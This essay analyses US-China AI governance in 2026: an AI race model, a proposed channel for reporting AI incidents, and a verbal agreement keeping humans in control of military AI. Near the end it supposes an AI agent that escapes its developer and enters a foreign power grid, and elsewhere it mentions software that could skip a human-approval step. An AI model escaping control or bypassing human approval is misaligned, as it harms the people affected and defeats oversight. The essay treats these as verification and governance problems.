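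| What each team knows | Capabilities vary widely, strong enmity (*μ* = 2, *e* = 1) | Capabilities are closer, moderate enmity (*μ* = 1, *e* = 0.5) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own | 33% | 56% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 42% |

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman concluded that danger rises as teams learn more about their own and each other's capabilities. The middle column fits this conclusion. In the right-hand column, it is still safest for teams to know nothing about anyone's capabilities, but if each team knows its own, it is safer for them to know each other's too. A weak team that cannot see its rival's capabilities assumes that it must gamble, even though the rival is sometimes weak too.

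The result rests on the strong assumptions that the first AI decides the whole outcome, safety precautions always slow a team down, capabilities never change, and teams cannot make agreements or punish each other later. It also assumes that uninformed teams know the true range of possible capabilities, which real governments often don't, as the missile gap showed. A government that wrongly thinks its rival is equally capable will cut safety unnecessarily, and accurate information would let it slow down. In the middle column, the leader is far enough ahead to take full precautions in a quarter of races, but it will take them only if it knows its lead.

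The model is a good argument against publishing each competitor's progress in a close race while leaving everyone free to race. It doesn't count against Baruch's kind of openness, which came with a ban on the activity inspectors were looking for, or against sharing methods that make safety easier to achieve.

### A channel for incidents

On 20 September 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Chinese officials in Manhattan and proposed that the two countries alert each other to serious AI incidents. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that Bessent kept chip export controls out of the proposal. According to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), the Chinese Commerce Ministry described the talks as the first dialogue on AI, held as part of the two countries' regular trade consultations.

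Trump and Xi approved the idea at the White House later that week. The two governments would set up a communication channel for AI incidents and a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits", with the next round due by November. The Americans called the subject "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term. Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that some people compared the channel to the Cold War "red telephone", but that it was unclear which incidents would count or what either side would have to tell the other.

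Washington and Moscow had been more exact in 1971, when they agreed to notify each other immediately of any accidental or unexplained incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon. A detonation is easy to define, but an AI incident could be anything from a chatbot that gives dangerous advice to a program that escapes its developer's control and attacks a power grid.

The Chinese side seems to have recognised the gap. Wallstreetcn's *玉渊谭天：中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary by the state broadcaster-linked account Yuyuantantian, cites a person involved in the Chinese negotiations as saying that time had been short in September and that the two sides would discuss specifics in November. It lists what they had to settle, including what counts as a serious loss of control, which incidents to report and how quickly, what information to share, and what happens to a side that doesn't report.

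The two governments also wanted different things from the dialogue. The Express Tribune reported in *China says dialogue with US 'important pathway' for advancing AI* (2026) that Guo Jiakun, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, called for the UN to play a central role in governing AI. Stan (2026) reported in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, rejected any drift towards "global governance". In 1946 it was Moscow that feared an international body with a hostile majority.

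### What Bessent promised in November

In New York on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command of them. He also confirmed the plan for a direct alert channel. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) quotes him as saying that the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". In September he had mentioned possible protocols on AI agents that nobody can control and on the spread of cyber and biological weapons to non-state groups.

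A week later Washington tightened its restrictions with a Commerce Department rule of 16 November, which requires overseas data centres that serve customers in China to identify the end users before giving them access to advanced American chips. The Los Angeles Times' *A divided Trump team closes ranks ahead of AI talks with China* (2026) reported that American officials would not negotiate over export controls. Beijing sees the controls as an attempt to hold China back, so the dialogue left out the American policy that China most wanted to discuss. The same article reported that the talks had produced little so far, and listed the alert channel among the subjects Bessent still had to discuss with the Chinese vice premier He Lifeng, so the channel was probably not working yet two months after the summit.

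### Shenzhen, 18 and 19 November

Trump landed in Shenzhen on 18 November for a meeting of Asia-Pacific leaders and met Xi the next day. Xi said the two countries should coordinate against AI's safety risks and always keep it under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). According to the Chinese account, the two countries would cooperate more on AI, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reported no major breakthrough. China's Commerce Ministry had threatened countermeasures over the new chip rule that week.

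Bessent reported the most specific result after the meeting. He told CNBC on 20 November that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not launch major military operations by itself. In the same interview, reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he said that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models.

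VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that neither government put the military understanding in a written statement. The Chinese foreign ministry's account mentions human control of AI in general but no limits on military systems. Centrum.cz's Czech article *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* compares the military understanding with the one President Biden and Xi reached in November 2024, that humans would keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Bessent's version covers far more operations than the 2024 one, and he left open whether a commander must approve each strike or only the whole operation. Neither side has explained how it would check the other's compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

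Checking would be very hard in any case. An inspector could see that a weapon had a button for a human to press, but not whether the human would have time to think before pressing it, or whether the software could skip the button in wartime.

Trump added on 20 November that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" on AI. WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) noted that he did not say what they would be or when the two governments would negotiate them. He had been reluctant to add any guardrails in September, so his tone, at least, had changed. The full dialogue had still not taken place. In Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), published on 24 November, the legal scholar Gilad Abiri suggested that it next cover what developers must do before they release a system. UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reported that both sides had confirmed the next round for 27 November.

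### What each side can see

Neither government has announced anything that would let the other examine a model. The alert channel would carry only what the sender chooses to report after something has gone wrong. Exchanging best practices would show Chinese officials how Americans test models, but not the test results or what companies have built and not released. Chinese analysts still cannot use Mythos 5.1, and the arrangement gives them no way to request access. Americans can already download China's open models, so the lack of access remains mostly on the Chinese side.

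An alert could still be useful if it contained information that an attacker would be unlikely to share. Suppose Chinese officials find an American AI agent inside their power network and think there is a 30% chance that somebody sent it deliberately. A message saying only that it was an accident should not change their minds, because an attacker would send the same message. Suppose instead that the message also explains how to find the agent and shut it down. A government whose agent had escaped might send that nine times in ten, and an attacker perhaps one time in ten, since it would ruin the attack. The probability that the agent was sent deliberately then falls from 30% to about 5%.

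But such a message also reveals to the rival what the agent can do and how it got in. A holder that keeps those details secret will send the version that proves nothing. The channel's ability to calm a crisis will therefore depend on what the governments share and how fast. Yuyuantantian's commentary raised both questions, and by late November neither government had published an answer.
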